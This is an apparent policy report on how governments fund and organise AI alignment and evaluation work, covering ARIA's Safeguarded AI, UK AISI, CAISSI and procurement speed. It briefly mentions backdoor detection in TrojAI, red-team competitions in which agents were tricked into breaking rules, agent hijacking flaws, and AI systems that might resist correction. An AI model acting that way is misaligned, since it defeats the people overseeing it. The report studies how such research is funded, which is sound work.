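Howell and colleagues tested how tightly a government should specify what it wants. Their study doesn't show whether one manager should choose the projects, because evaluators' scores decided the winners in both competitions. The results are a reason not to specify the product. ARPA-E's battery target avoided this by setting the required performance and leaving the design open. For AI, an official could ask for a monitor that catches a certain share of sabotage attempts without saying how it should work. A fully open call would suit testing tools, which companies may already be building for their own customers. It would probably do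 less for alignment theory, which has no product to adapt and no military buyer.

### Safeguarded AI

ARIA's Safeguarded AI is the clearest attempt to use this model for AI safety. It has £59 million, nearly four times the £15 million that UK AISI's Alignment Project started with (Transformer, *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*). Its first programme director was David Dalrymple, a software engineer who had spent years on mathematical approaches to AI safety.

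In *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple (2024) argued that finding no problem in an evaluation reveals little about what a model will do with untested questions, because testers can try only a finite number. He proposed a "gatekeeper" that would allow an AI system to operate only with a mathematical guarantee. For a power grid, human experts working with AI would write a mathematical model of the grid and set a limit on the probability of serious harm. Another AI system would produce a controller for the grid and a proof that the controller stays within the limit. A small, trusted program would then check the proof.

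The programme had three technical areas. The first would develop the modelling language, software and proof checker. The second would train AI systems to write the models and proofs. The third would apply the results to areas such as electricity grids, supply chains and clinical trials. By the end, Dalrymple wanted a working demonstration in at least one area where full use would be worth billions of pounds. He hoped this would persuade scientists and governments to use powerful AI only behind such safeguards until its dangers were under control. He thought they would do so only if they believed that the work would take less than 15 years and that safeguarded AI would meanwhile deliver more than 5 percent of the economic value of unrestricted AI.

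ARIA spread the money for theory widely. Innovate UK's *Safeguarded AI* advertised 10 to 16 awards and up to £3.5 million for the first year. According to ARIA's *Funded projects*, it eventually supported at least 18 theory teams, including groups at Oxford, York and Pisa and two independent researchers. Many of these teams work on category theory, a branch of mathematics that describes how complicated systems fit together from simpler parts. One project, led by Vanessa Kosoy, was on learning-theoretic AI safety, which is closer to traditional alignment theory. In the applications area, a start-up called HASH interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of those chains.

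ARIA offered £18 million for machine-learning work to a single British nonprofit in its June 2025 call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2025). The nonprofit needed strong security and a board committed to the public interest. Companies and universities could not host the work, though they could set up a separate nonprofit that did. Applicants needed promises of at least £3.6 million from other funders. They also had to predict how much progress would come from their own work and how much from general improvements in AI.

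In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that every leading AI model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought that ordinary commercial models would soon do much of what the £18 million was meant to achieve, and that he would probably reject every applicant. When he mentioned this to ARIA's chief technology officer close to the October deadline, the officer replied, "What if we just stop it right now?", and the chief executive agreed during a call.

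ARIA decided to spend the £18 million on the software tools instead. It later cancelled the second round of applications to physical systems and shifted the focus to cybersecurity. According to the update on ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, it did so because the original plan had assumed that companies might not make dangerous AI openly available, and they had. In May 2026 Ammann, the new programme director, added on the same page that an early international agreement to use gatekeepers had become less likely.

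ARIA made these decisions quickly. A peer-reviewed programme would probably have gone ahead with the award, because its panel would have been responsible for choosing the best applicant, not for reconsidering the competition. But stopping an award before it starts is much easier than closing a laboratory or dismissing a team, so the episode is weak evidence of whether ARIA would end a failing project. The decision also depended heavily on one person's forecast of AI progress. Some applicants had spent months on their proposals, although ARIA had paid up to five teams to prepare them.

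The change also took the programme further from alignment. Its current call, described on ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* funding page, is for teams to build secure software with machine-checked proofs in eight-week sprints, while a separate red team attacks what they build. This could make it harder for criminals or a rogue AI system to break into a power station, but it does not align an AI system with what its users intend. Ammann acknowledges that AI's usefulness in this work still depends on how aligned and reliable the models are. The programme runs until the end of 2027, so it is too early to judge whether the new plan is better than the old one.

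### Goals that a manager can check

Safeguarded AI's new direction follows an American precedent. DARPA's HACMS, a software security programme, funded software mathematically proven to be free of certain flaws. Kathleen Fisher, who led it, is now ARIA's chief executive. According to Ammann, the verified software withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a helicopter. The main drawback was the human effort needed for proofs, which grew quickly with the size of the software. ARIA hopes that AI can do most of this work.

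IARPA, the research agency for American intelligence, took a different approach in TrojAI, which began in 2019. Teams tried to detect backdoors, hidden triggers that make an AI model misbehave. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a government laboratory, trained the test models, so it knew which had backdoors. It published the teams' scores, which let officials see whose method worked without having to trust anyone's judgement.

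Both programmes had goals that someone could check, and the model seems to require them. A manager who chooses alone will sometimes choose badly, but if the goal is checkable, a missed milestone reveals the mistake and the manager can stop the project. Without such a goal, the government has replaced a panel's opinion with one person's and given that person more money to spend.

ARPA's own history is a partial counterexample, because it shows that a programme manager can do without a numerical target. In 1962 the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider took over its computing office and supported a broad vision of people working directly with computers, with no target as precise as ARPA-E's price for a battery. That work helped lead to the internet. But a manager still needs some way to recognise failure, and Licklider had one, because anyone who used one of the new machines could tell whether it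 responded.

Several alignment problems meet that standard, including how to catch a model trained to cheat. Researchers can test a safeguard by hiring experts to attack it for a fixed number of hours. They can study how people might supervise an AI system that knows more than its supervisors by giving non-experts questions whose answers specialists already know. Success on these tests may not carry over to a more capable system with goals that nobody deliberately gave it, so a manager would have to keep making the tests harder and more realistic.

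Proofs offer stronger evidence because they cover every case in the mathematical model, not just the ones a tester thought of. Dalrymple pointed out that this also makes a proof checker harder for an AI system to cheat. But someone still has to write the model, and if a model of a power grid leaves out a way the controller could cause a blackout, the grid can fail even though the proof is correct. So Ammann wants better tools for people to examine the assumptions behind a proof. A second ARIA programme, Scaling Trust, supports research on "self-proving" models, which learn to give a checkable proof with each answer, according to ARIA's *Funded projects*. This would work for questions that have a precise definition of a correct answer.

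The hardest alignment problems do not have clear milestones. Nobody knows how to check whether a system that behaves well in every test would still do so once it had the power to resist correction. A mathematician can prove a theorem about an idealised learner, but no milestone shows whether real AI systems resemble that learner. A government could still appoint a manager to work on such questions, but it would be relying on that person's judgement, and three years would probably be too short to find out whether that judgement was good.

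## How do governments pay for alignment and evaluation work today?

UK AISI's annual budget is larger than ARIA's total budget for its Safeguarded AI programme. UK AISI employs its own researchers, brings in outside testers and awards grants, functions that the United States mostly spreads across several agencies. Its American counterpart, CAISI, is much smaller and relies heavily on partners.

### Budget and powers of UK AISI

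The UK AI Security Institute reports that it receives £66 million per financial year and has more than 100 technical staff. It has priority access to over £1.5 billion of public computing. Its interim director came from the intelligence agency GCHQ, and its chief scientist and research director have led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford.

The Treasury's 2025 Spending Review gave the institute £240 million of the £2 billion for the government's AI plan, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. Highways Magazine reports that the £2 billion covers 2026-27 to 2029-30, so the institute's share would average £60 million a year. In October 2026 the government promised a total of another £120 million for testing, research and technical standards, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). If the institute spends the new money evenly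 up to 2030, it will have roughly £100 million a year, including the earlier funding.

Britain opened the institute in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. The technology secretary renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and told a parliamentary committee that the new name better reflected its focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and fraud (Kyle, 2025). Most of these risks come from people misusing AI, but the institute kept its alignment team and launched its largest grant programme five months after the name change.

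In July 2026 the prime minister broke up the institute's parent department. The institute moved to the Cabinet Office, along with responsibility for AI strategy and for getting the public sector to use more AI (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*, 2026). This puts it closer to the prime minister, but also in the same department as officials whose job is to promote the technology it tests.

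It has no power to approve or block a model. Its role is to build an evidence base and inform government decisions, according to a minister's April 2026 answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In November 2026 it warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody has reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, as The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports.

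### Testing unreleased models

UK AISI tests leading models before their release and tells the developers what it finds. In June 2026, a government spokesperson told the House of Lords that the institute was one of only a handful of organisations with early access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that the institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities in such tests. The count shows that testers find things the companies missed, but it gives little indication of how serious the faults were or how many remain.

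Cavanaugh and Camilleri also point out that the institute cannot compel a company to share a model, so it depends on companies' goodwill. Its access depends on the US government too. In the same Lords debate, another member said that President Trump had given Anthropic less than 90 minutes to make Mythos and Fable unavailable to non-US citizens. An agreement with the developer offers limited protection if a foreign government can lose access to a model that quickly.

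The AI Security Institute also tests open models, which anyone can download. It recently found that two Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The gap gives governments a rough estimate of how long they have between seeing a dangerous ability in a closed model and facing it in an open one that no company can withdraw.

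An AI agent may fail to break into a computer network when testers allow it a little computing power, but succeed when they allow it much more. The institute therefore argued in July 2026 that any estimate of cyber risk should state the computing budget used, because "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). A tester with less money could run the same test on the same model and honestly report a lower risk.

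### Inspect and outside testers

In May 2024 the institute released Inspect, its software for running evaluations, for anyone to use and modify. A test in Inspect has three main parts: a set of problems, a procedure the model follows to attempt them (such as answering directly or working step by step with tools), and a scorer that grades the result. Because the parts are separate, a researcher can run the same problems on a new model or use a stricter scorer without rewriting the whole test. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that AI safety nonprofits around the world have adopted the institute's tools. Langley's wind tunnels provided the same kind of public service to aircraft manufacturers. This work suits an in-house laboratory because the staff who maintain the software also use it every day.

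The institute buys some expertise from outside. In 2023 its predecessor, the Frontier AI Taskforce, brought in specialist groups such as ARC Evals, now called METR, and the security firm Trail of Bits while it was still hiring. In 2025 the institute backed a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan, in which people tried to trick 22 AI agents into breaking their rules. Entrants made 1.8 million attempts, and more than 60,000 worked. Unlike an OSRD contract, a competition pays for success. This works when a successful attack is easy to verify and thousands of people can try, but it would not work for a theorem that only a few people could attempt.

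### The Alignment Project

The AI Security Institute's main programme for alignment is a grant fund, the Alignment Project, launched on 30 July 2025 with over £15 million. *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* sets out two main questions. The first is how to prevent AI systems from taking actions that threaten collective security, even when they try to, and the second is how to design systems that do not attempt such actions. Applicants could request between £50,000 and £1 million, and could also receive computing resources, advice from the institute's alignment researchers and, for commercial ideas, private investment.

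The AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes how the competition worked. The institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It assessed them all for relevance, feasibility, innovation, "actionability" and team strength, then shortlisted 101 and helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets. Expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals, and 60 projects won funding.

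About one in 13 applicants succeeded, compared with nearly six in ten of those shortlisted. The first cut therefore eliminated far more applicants than the expert review did. The process combines features of NIH and ARPA-E competitions, since outside experts judged proposals that government specialists had already selected and helped to shape. This reduces the risk that reviewers from other fields will fund work that is alignment research in name only. It also means that the institute's own view of alignment strongly influences what outsiders study.

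The winners included people who would probably not have applied to a narrower programme. The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are using the economics of incentives and information to study how to control AI systems. They are studying memory, among other subjects, because a developer can deliberately make an AI system forget something, which an employer can't do with a person. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are testing a training method whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution. Developers can't currently predict which of many possible solutions a training run will settle on, and Silverstein and Ganguli hope a more predictable method would make it possible to steer training towards a safer one. Both teams can use what they already know, which lowers the cost of changing subject that Myers measured at NIH. It is still an open question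 whether predictable training leads to safer systems, and the Stanford project will test part of it.

A third award went to LawZero, a nonprofit that Yoshua Bengio founded. It is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them, in language that people can read. Bengio also sits on the Alignment Project's advisory board, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, and leads one of the Canadian projects. This is the kind of overlap that worried Truman, but it is not evidence of favouritism, because the institute's account of the selection mentions the reviewers and the moderation board, not the advisory board.

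New partners had raised the total to £27 million by February 2026, when the institute announced the awards. The partners include the Canadian and Australian governments, several charities and investors, and the AI companies OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Anthropic. The average award is about £450,000, several times the size of Canada's early grants, but the whole fund equals about five months of UK AISI's own budget.

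The institute said in February that applications for a second round would open in the summer. The UK Government now says on the programme's website, without giving a reason, that a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, though UK AISI expects to run other academic grants. We can only guess at the cause. The move to the Cabinet Office that summer may have delayed decisions, or the small alignment team may be busy supervising 60 new projects. Any researcher who spent the spring preparing an application, or university deciding whether to hire in alignment, now has reason not to rely on the next round.

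### Grants with milestones

UK AISI's smaller Challenge Fund resembles a contract more closely. It has £5 million, according to SC Magazine UK's *Government Offers AI Development Research Fund*, and offers universities and nonprofits £50,000 to £200,000 per project for work on subjects such as misuse and safeguards. According to the AI Security Institute's *Grants*, applicants send a short expression of interest and hear back in two to four weeks. They then typically spend two weeks writing a full application with a member of the institute's staff, and the institute decides within another four weeks.

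After that, the institute pays monthly in arrears, provided the researchers have reported on their milestones. This gives officials a way to stop a weak project early, as OSRD did by letting a six-month contract lapse. Unlike a large university, a new nonprofit may struggle to pay salaries while it waits for the money, though the institute can pay in advance in exceptional cases. An earlier scheme, the Systemic Safety Grants, supports 20 projects on what happens when hospitals, banks and power grids come to depend on AI.

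### CAISSI

The American centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Commerce Department's measurement laboratory. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts its allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what UK AISI gets. The £120 million that Britain added in October ($161 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*) is about 16 times CAISSI's annual allocation.

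The government hired a director for the centre in April 2026 and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of the parent institute has been acting director since. The centre has stopped publishing its test reports, and officials have asked its staff to report informally to the White House.

CAISI examines models under voluntary agreements. It signed the first two in August 2024, with OpenAI and Anthropic, for access to major models before and after release. The agreements have produced useful results. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that the centre had found two previously unknown weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined them with other tricks could take control of the session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. A company has an obvious reason to welcome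 the discovery of a fault that would hurt its customers and is quick to fix. Voluntary agreements might work less well if the centre found a danger that only a long delay could fix.

With so little money, the centre also depends on work that others pay for. In February 2025 it announced a CRADA, an unpaid joint research agreement, with Scale AI, a company that builds tests and training data for AI. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes the first product, DualChem, which appeared 20 months later. DualChem is a set of 600 questions about chemistry that could be used for both harmless and harmful purposes, including molecule design and synthesis procedures. The government chose the subject, experts selected the questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them. The questions stay private so that developers cannot train their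 models on them.

Scale tested about 30 leading models. They typically answered half the questions correctly, and the best reached about 67 percent. Their judgement was more worrying. A model should be more willing to answer when the risk is low and the benefit high, but Scale found no such pattern. Models usually answered even when they had recognised that a question might have a dangerous use.

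These results show that the models' safeguards do not correspond well to risk in chemistry. They are weaker evidence of how much a model would help a novice make a weapon, since a correct answer is only useful to someone who can follow it in a laboratory. Measuring that help would require a trial comparing people who have the model with people who do not. Scale also has a commercial interest in the method, which its head of policy said it could repeat "over and over again" for other subjects. Meta, an AI developer, bought 49 percent of Scale in June 2025.

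### Nuclear tests at the national laboratories

CAISI has no weapons designers, so it needs the Energy Department's laboratories for questions that involve nuclear secrets. In November 2024 it set up a task force on national security testing whose members included the Defense Department, the Energy Department and ten national laboratories. In a memorandum the month before, the president had told the Energy Department to develop its own tests of whether AI models increase nuclear and radiological risks.

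The best-documented project is with Anthropic. From April 2024, specialists from the NNSA, which oversees the weapons laboratories, questioned Anthropic's models to test whether they would reveal dangerous information. The two sides then worked on turning that knowledge into a safeguard. The specialists could not give Anthropic nuclear secrets, and Anthropic did not want to give the government its users' conversations, so the NNSA wrote a list of warning signs that it could safely share. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a program that sorts conversations about nuclear subjects into worrying and harmless ones, and tested it on invented examples. In August 2025 the company reported that the classifier was right 96 percent of the time in preliminary tests.

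Invented examples may be easier to classify than questions from someone hiding their purpose, so the figure may be too optimistic. The arrangement is still a good model, because each side kept its secrets and the result was deployed on a commercial product, which a university on a grant could not have done.

Other laboratory work aims to use AI rather than test whether it is safe. The Genesis Mission, which President Trump ordered in November 2025, combines the Energy Department's supercomputers and scientific data with AI models to speed up research in fields such as energy and materials. Its goal is to double the productivity of American science within a decade. Counting its budget as evaluation spending would greatly exaggerate the American total. The same goes for Britain's new £100 million AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect biological threats.

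### Canada, the European Union and Singapore

Canada has two funding streams of its own and also contributes to the Alignment Project. Contributing lets a small institute support alignment research without running its own international competition.

The EU AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the EU's AI Act for general-purpose models, mostly buys its technical expertise. In 2025 it invited bids for contracts worth €9.08 million, divided into six parts: chemical, biological and nuclear risks; cyberattacks; loss of control; harmful manipulation; wider social risks; and software to evaluate AI agents. The office also has legal powers that its counterparts lack. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand access to a model to evaluate it, and to fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The office still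 needs people who can carry out the evaluations, and an outside firm it hires may also want work from the companies it tests.

In 2024 Singapore made the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University its AI safety institute. The government had set up the centre two years earlier with S$50 million. The centre has specialised in testing whether a model's safeguards work in languages other than English, a problem that American and British testers are less likely to notice. In 2025 it led a joint exercise with other countries' institutes in ten languages, including Malay, Telugu and Kiswahili.

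| Body | Main arrangement | Public money | Staff | Main tasks | Power to demand a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | In-house laboratory, plus contracts and grants | £66 million a year, with £120 million more promised | Over 100 technical staff | Model testing, tools, alignment research | No |
| CAISSI | In-house team, voluntary agreements and CRADAs | About $10 million a year | Small team, acting director | Model testing, measurement standards | No |
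| US national laboratories | Mostly contractor-run government laboratories | Part of larger laboratory budgets | Weapons scientists and other specialists | Tests that need classified knowledge | No |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | Grants and directed government research | C$50 million over five years, with C$50 million more promised | Mainly university and government researchers | Broad AI safety research | No |
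| EU AI Office | Research contracts | €9.08 million tender | About 125 in the whole office in 2025 | Enforcing the AI Act | Yes |
| Singapore's institute | Government-funded university centre | S$50 million from 2022 | University researchers | Testing methods, especially across languages | No |

The American centre, CAISSI, has very roughly $7 million to $10 million a year, as do its counterparts in Canada and Singapore, so UK AISI's budget is the outlier. CAISSI differs from the others because most of the leading developers are in the United States.

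### Charities and companies

Private funding for alignment is similar in size to the public grants. In February 2025 Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) invited proposals for technical AI safety research and expected to spend about $40 million over five months, a little more than the Alignment Project's total funding. A government grant fund of this size therefore adds substantially to the field but doesn't dominate it, and a researcher whom a public panel rejects may still find private funding.

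Company spending is much harder to measure, because alignment researchers share staff, computers and models with colleagues who make the systems more capable. Companies' promises are an unreliable guide to what they spend. In 2023 OpenAI said it would devote 20 percent of the computing it had secured to a new alignment team, but disbanded the team within a year, and *Fortune* reported that the team never received that much. The British figures give a better idea of scale. OpenAI gave the Alignment Project £5.6 million, while OpenAI and Anthropic have together offered the AI Biosecurity Lab up to £200 million in credits for using their models. Credits cost a company less than their face value, and the biosecurity work also gives it a prominent government customer.

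## Which arrangement is fastest?

Canada's government announced the money for its AI safety institute on 7 April 2024, and CIFAR announced the first grants 14 months later. The institute did not exist for slightly more than half of that time, so a quicker grant competition would have shortened only the remainder.

A government has to decide to fund the work, sign an agreement, build a team and get the result used, and each step can cause a delay. The funding decision depends on politicians under every arrangement. Contracts, laboratories and grants differ mainly in how long it takes to sign an agreement and build a team, and both steps go much faster when the government can use an agreement or team that already exists.

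### Signing an agreement

*Defense Contracts* (2024), a report by Congress's auditors, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), puts the median time from requesting offers to signing at 32 days for US defence awards above $250,000 in the 2022 fiscal year. Most of these awards were orders under contracts that officials had already negotiated. New contracts took longer, with medians over four years of 97 days for a stand-alone contract and 179 days for a framework contract, under which officials can place later orders. Awards of $50 million or more took 255 days in 2022, up from 185 in 2019. The figures cover everything from office supplies to aircraft, and they leave out the time officials spend working out what they want.

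Orders under existing contracts took a median of only 21 days, but automated supply orders pull that figure down. The Army, Navy and Air Force needed 38 to 50 days, which is a better guide. An agency that expects to need AI evaluations could negotiate a framework contract with several testing firms, then order a test when a new model appears.

Other transactions avoid most procurement rules, so they ought to be faster. The Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that uses them to buy commercial technology, aims to sign within 60 to 90 days, but even that target is not far below the median for an ordinary stand-alone contract. Other transactions have a clearer advantage in attracting companies that dislike the government's standard terms on accounting and intellectual property.

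Grants take longer. NSF's *FY 2027 Annual Performance Plan and FY 2025 Annual Performance Report* gives an average of 6.49 months from proposal to decision in the 2025 fiscal year, up from 5.87 the year before. The agency has lost over 35 percent of its workforce, according to FABBS's *National Science Board Convenes* (2026), and this probably contributed to the increase. FASEB's *Washington Update* reports that NSF also struggles to recruit reviewers in small or fast-moving fields. Alignment is both small and fast-moving.

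NSF's average leaves out the time applicants spend writing proposals. In its 2023 AI safety competition, the first deadline came 88 days after the call. If NSF then took its 2025 average time to decide, the process would last more than nine months from call to decision. NIH is no quicker under its standard calendar. A researcher who applies for a new grant in February can start in September at the earliest, and often has to wait until December.

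The Alignment Project planned to be much faster. Under the UK government's timetable, applicants had six weeks from the launch on 30 July 2025, the first assessment would take one week, and decisions would follow between 5 and 19 November. The government announced the awards on 20 February 2026, 205 days after the launch and about three months later than planned, though some winners may have heard earlier. The project received more than 800 applications, which was probably more than the organisers expected and too many to assess carefully in a week. Part of the delay was useful, because the organisers spent it helping shortlisted applicants improve their proposals.

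| Arrangement | What the figure measures | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Order under an existing US defence contract | Request for offers to signature | Median 21 days |
| New stand-alone US defence contract | Request for offers to signature | Median 97 days |
| Other transaction, Defense Innovation Unit | Solicitation to signature | Target of 60 to 90 days |
| UK AISI Challenge Fund | Expression of interest to decision | 8 to 10 weeks, as advertised |
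| NSF grant | Proposal to decision | Average 6.5 months in 2025 |
| NIH grant | Deadline to earliest start | About 7 to 10 months |
| Alignment Project | Launch to announcement of awards | 205 days |
| UK AISI itself | Opening to first published test results | 200 days |

### Building a team and getting results used

Britain opened its institute on 2 November 2023 and published its first test results, on five publicly available models, on 20 May 2024. In June, Anthropic said the institute had also tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet before the model's release. The new government laboratory therefore produced findings in about the time the Alignment Project later took to choose its researchers.

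This comparison makes the laboratory look faster than it was, because the institute grew out of a taskforce that ministers had announced in April 2023 with £100 million. The first published results came nearly 13 months after that announcement. Few new agencies would get political support so quickly, and normal hiring rules would slow them further. NSF took an average of 123 days to hire a member of staff in 2025. OSRD avoided this problem by borrowing scientists from universities and companies.

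A laboratory saves more time on its second task than on its first, because its staff are already in place. UK AISI can move its own staff to a new model without another competition. A university that wins a grant may have to advertise for a postdoctoral researcher, then wait for whoever it hires to finish another job. An established research group can start much sooner, which is one reason funders under time pressure tend to choose familiar institutions.

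Getting a result used is the longest step in weapons buying. In June 2025 GAO reported that major US defence programmes expected to take almost 12 years to deliver a first usable version, so saving a few months on the contract would hardly matter. The results of AI evaluations can be used much sooner. OpenAI took one business day to fix the faults that the American testing centre found in ChatGPT Agent, and in such cases nearly all the delay a government can remove comes before the test. A new training method would take longer to adopt, because a developer would first have to check that the method works on its models and does not make them less useful.

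### How Covid-19 research got its money

The pandemic tested how quickly modern agencies can move. *Crisis Innovation Policy from World War II to COVID-19* (Gross and Sampat, 2021) compares the American response with OSRD's work during the war. By late April 2020 NIH had an extra $3.5 billion, but its normal peer review was too slow. The agency gave priority to one-year supplements to existing grants, which need no peer review, and sped up its review of new applications. A supplement works much like an order under an existing contract, since the agency has already checked the researcher and the university. UK AISI could offer similar supplements to its 60 Alignment Project grantees if a new model raised an urgent question.

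Operation Warp Speed, the government's vaccine programme, worked mainly through BARDA, a small agency created in 2006 to help develop drugs and vaccines for emergencies. By April 2021 BARDA's Covid contracts totalled $26.5 billion, compared with roughly $4 billion in NIH grants. BARDA paid for clinical trials, paid for factories before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, and promised to buy doses at set prices. Warp Speed supported eight vaccines in parallel, as OSRD had supported several ways of making bomb material.

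In July 2020 the US government used an "other transaction" agreement to order 100 million doses of Pfizer's Covid-19 vaccine for $1.95 billion. It would pay only if regulators authorised the vaccine and Pfizer delivered the doses. Regulators authorised it on 11 December, less than five months after the agreement and 11 months after Chinese researchers published the virus's genetic sequence. The previous record for developing a vaccine was four years.

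The contracts were only partly responsible. Pfizer and its partner BioNTech had started months earlier with their own money, and Gross and Sampat stress that earlier investment in the underlying technology was crucial. A promise to buy also works only if officials can define and test the product. They could write such a contract for a sabotage monitor, but not for a theory of how AI systems acquire goals.

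OSRD organised work on dozens of problems, whereas the Covid effort concentrated on vaccines and relied more on companies to do the research. During Covid, nobody had OSRD's job of listing the open questions, assigning them to researchers and turning the answers into advice, so research on masks or school closures was much less organised. Vaccines also had to pass through state governments and a fragmented healthcare system, while OSRD's devices went to a single military customer. Gross and Sampat suggest that older agencies with fixed routines may struggle to change direction in a crisis, but caution that politics may also explain why BARDA got the money.

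Fast Grants, a private, donor-funded programme, showed that grants can be made quickly. The economist Tyler Cowen, the technology executive Patrick Collison and the bioengineer Patrick Hsu started it in April 2020. The application took scientists less than half an hour, and about 20 reviewers helped choose among applications. The first applicants got decisions within 48 hours, and later ones within two weeks. The programme eventually made more than 260 grants worth over $50 million, including support for a Yale saliva test that regulators authorised in August 2020.

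When the founders surveyed recipients, 64 percent said the work would not have happened without the grant. Gratitude is likely to have inflated that figure, and the survey did not compare recipients with similar scientists whom the programme rejected. The programme is strong evidence that reviewers can decide in days, but it does little to show that they choose as well as a slower panel would. Most recipients also had laboratories and staff already, so they could start as soon as the money arrived. An alignment fund that copied the method would help established groups far more than it would help a cryptographer or economist new to the subject.

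### How many models appear during one grant cycle?

Anthropic released three versions of its largest publicly available model while the Alignment Project was choosing its grantees: Claude Opus 4.1 on 5 August 2025, Opus 4.5 on 24 November and Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026. The average interval was 92 days. If each release counts as a generation, the calculation is short:

- Alignment Project, launch to awards: 205 ÷ 92 = 2.2 generations
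- NSF, call to decision at the 2025 average: about 285 ÷ 92 = 3.1 generations
- A three-year project after the award: 1,095 ÷ 92 = 11.9 generations

Version numbers are a crude measure because some releases change little, but these releases changed quite a lot. METR, an independent evaluator, measures software tasks by how long a human expert needs to do them, and estimates the length of task that a model completes half the time. According to *The Autonomous Frontier*, that length rose from 2 hours 17 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025 to 4 hours 49 minutes for Opus 4.5 in November. The second estimate is very uncertain, ranging from under 2 hours to over 20.

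Progress has since become faster. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. At that pace, as much progress would happen during a 205-day competition as used to happen in 410 days. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR's estimate falls to 1.4 times the earlier pace when it includes other companies' models, which would make the equivalent wait 287 days. Other choices in the analysis give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace.

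Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check the result. But in April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) had already found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures, so the change is unlikely to be limited to one company or method.

METR completed its study in 11 weeks, less time than a typical grant panel takes to choose a project. It already had a team, and Anthropic gave it access. A researcher who proposes to test a particular model through an NSF grant will probably start after the developer has replaced that model more than once. Funders can reduce this problem by paying for a question or a testing method and letting researchers switch models without permission.

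### Does theory lose less from delay?

Defenders of grants can reply that a good theorem still holds after a company releases a new model. This is a fair point about many of the Alignment Project's awards, which are in fields such as mathematics, learning theory and economics. A test of how well a safeguard works on Opus 4.1 lost much of its practical value within months, but a proof about what a weak checker can verify would still hold for Opus 4.6.

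But theory is still useful only if it is ready in time, and it is hard to speed up. Gross and Sampat point out that OSRD mostly had to use the basic science that existed when the war began. A funder who waits until a crisis to support theory has probably waited too long. A 205-day competition uses 28 percent of the remaining time if dangerous systems are two years away, but less than 3 percent if they are 20 years away.

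Training follows the academic calendar, so a short delay in funding can set it back a year. Many doctoral programmes make offers in early spring for the following autumn, so a professor who wins a grant in February may still be able to take on a new student that year, while one who wins it in May may have to wait until the next. Regular competitions matter more for training than quick ones. For someone deciding whether to train in alignment, the Alignment Project's missing second round is a greater loss than the three-month delay to its first.

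### What hurried funding has cost

Speed caused several kinds of waste during the pandemic. Researchers ran many separate trials of one drug, hydroxychloroquine, and trials competed for a limited supply of patients. OSRD's medical branch had avoided this with penicillin by allocating patients and the scarce drug among investigators. Scientists also published Covid papers faster than anyone could check them. Journals retracted some, but other researchers often kept citing them.

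Warp Speed's manufacturing contracts had failures too. In June 2020 BARDA reserved space at a Baltimore factory run by Emergent BioSolutions, in a $628 million deal. The following spring the company found it had contaminated a batch of Johnson & Johnson vaccine, enough for about 15 million doses. The government could accept such losses because each month without a vaccine cost far more. The same argument is much weaker for harm to people, such as OSRD's experiments on prisoners, which Gross and Sampat include among the decisions OSRD made for speed.

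Flexible agreements can also make failure harder to detect. GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025) found that the Defense Department spent more than $18 billion through them in fiscal year 2024 but did not know how many prototypes had led to production. The Army used one, worth up to $21.9 billion over ten years, to buy augmented-reality headsets from Microsoft. Technical faults delayed the headsets, and the Army later cut the programme and planned a new competition. A slower contract might also have failed, but officials would have known more about costs.

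In AI evaluation, the scarce resource is time with an unreleased model. If three agencies run the same chemistry test in the two weeks before a release, they waste that time, much as the duplicate drug trials used patients needlessly. They can avoid this by dividing the tests beforehand, which takes a few meetings and does not delay anyone.

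## Which arrangement can protect secrets without burying the findings?

Agencies that split up the testing of a new model have to share their results, but secrecy rules can prevent this. These rules protect four different things, each from different people and for a different length of time.

### Four kinds of secret

| Secret | Who should not see it | Usual protection | Who can hold it |
|---|---|---|---|
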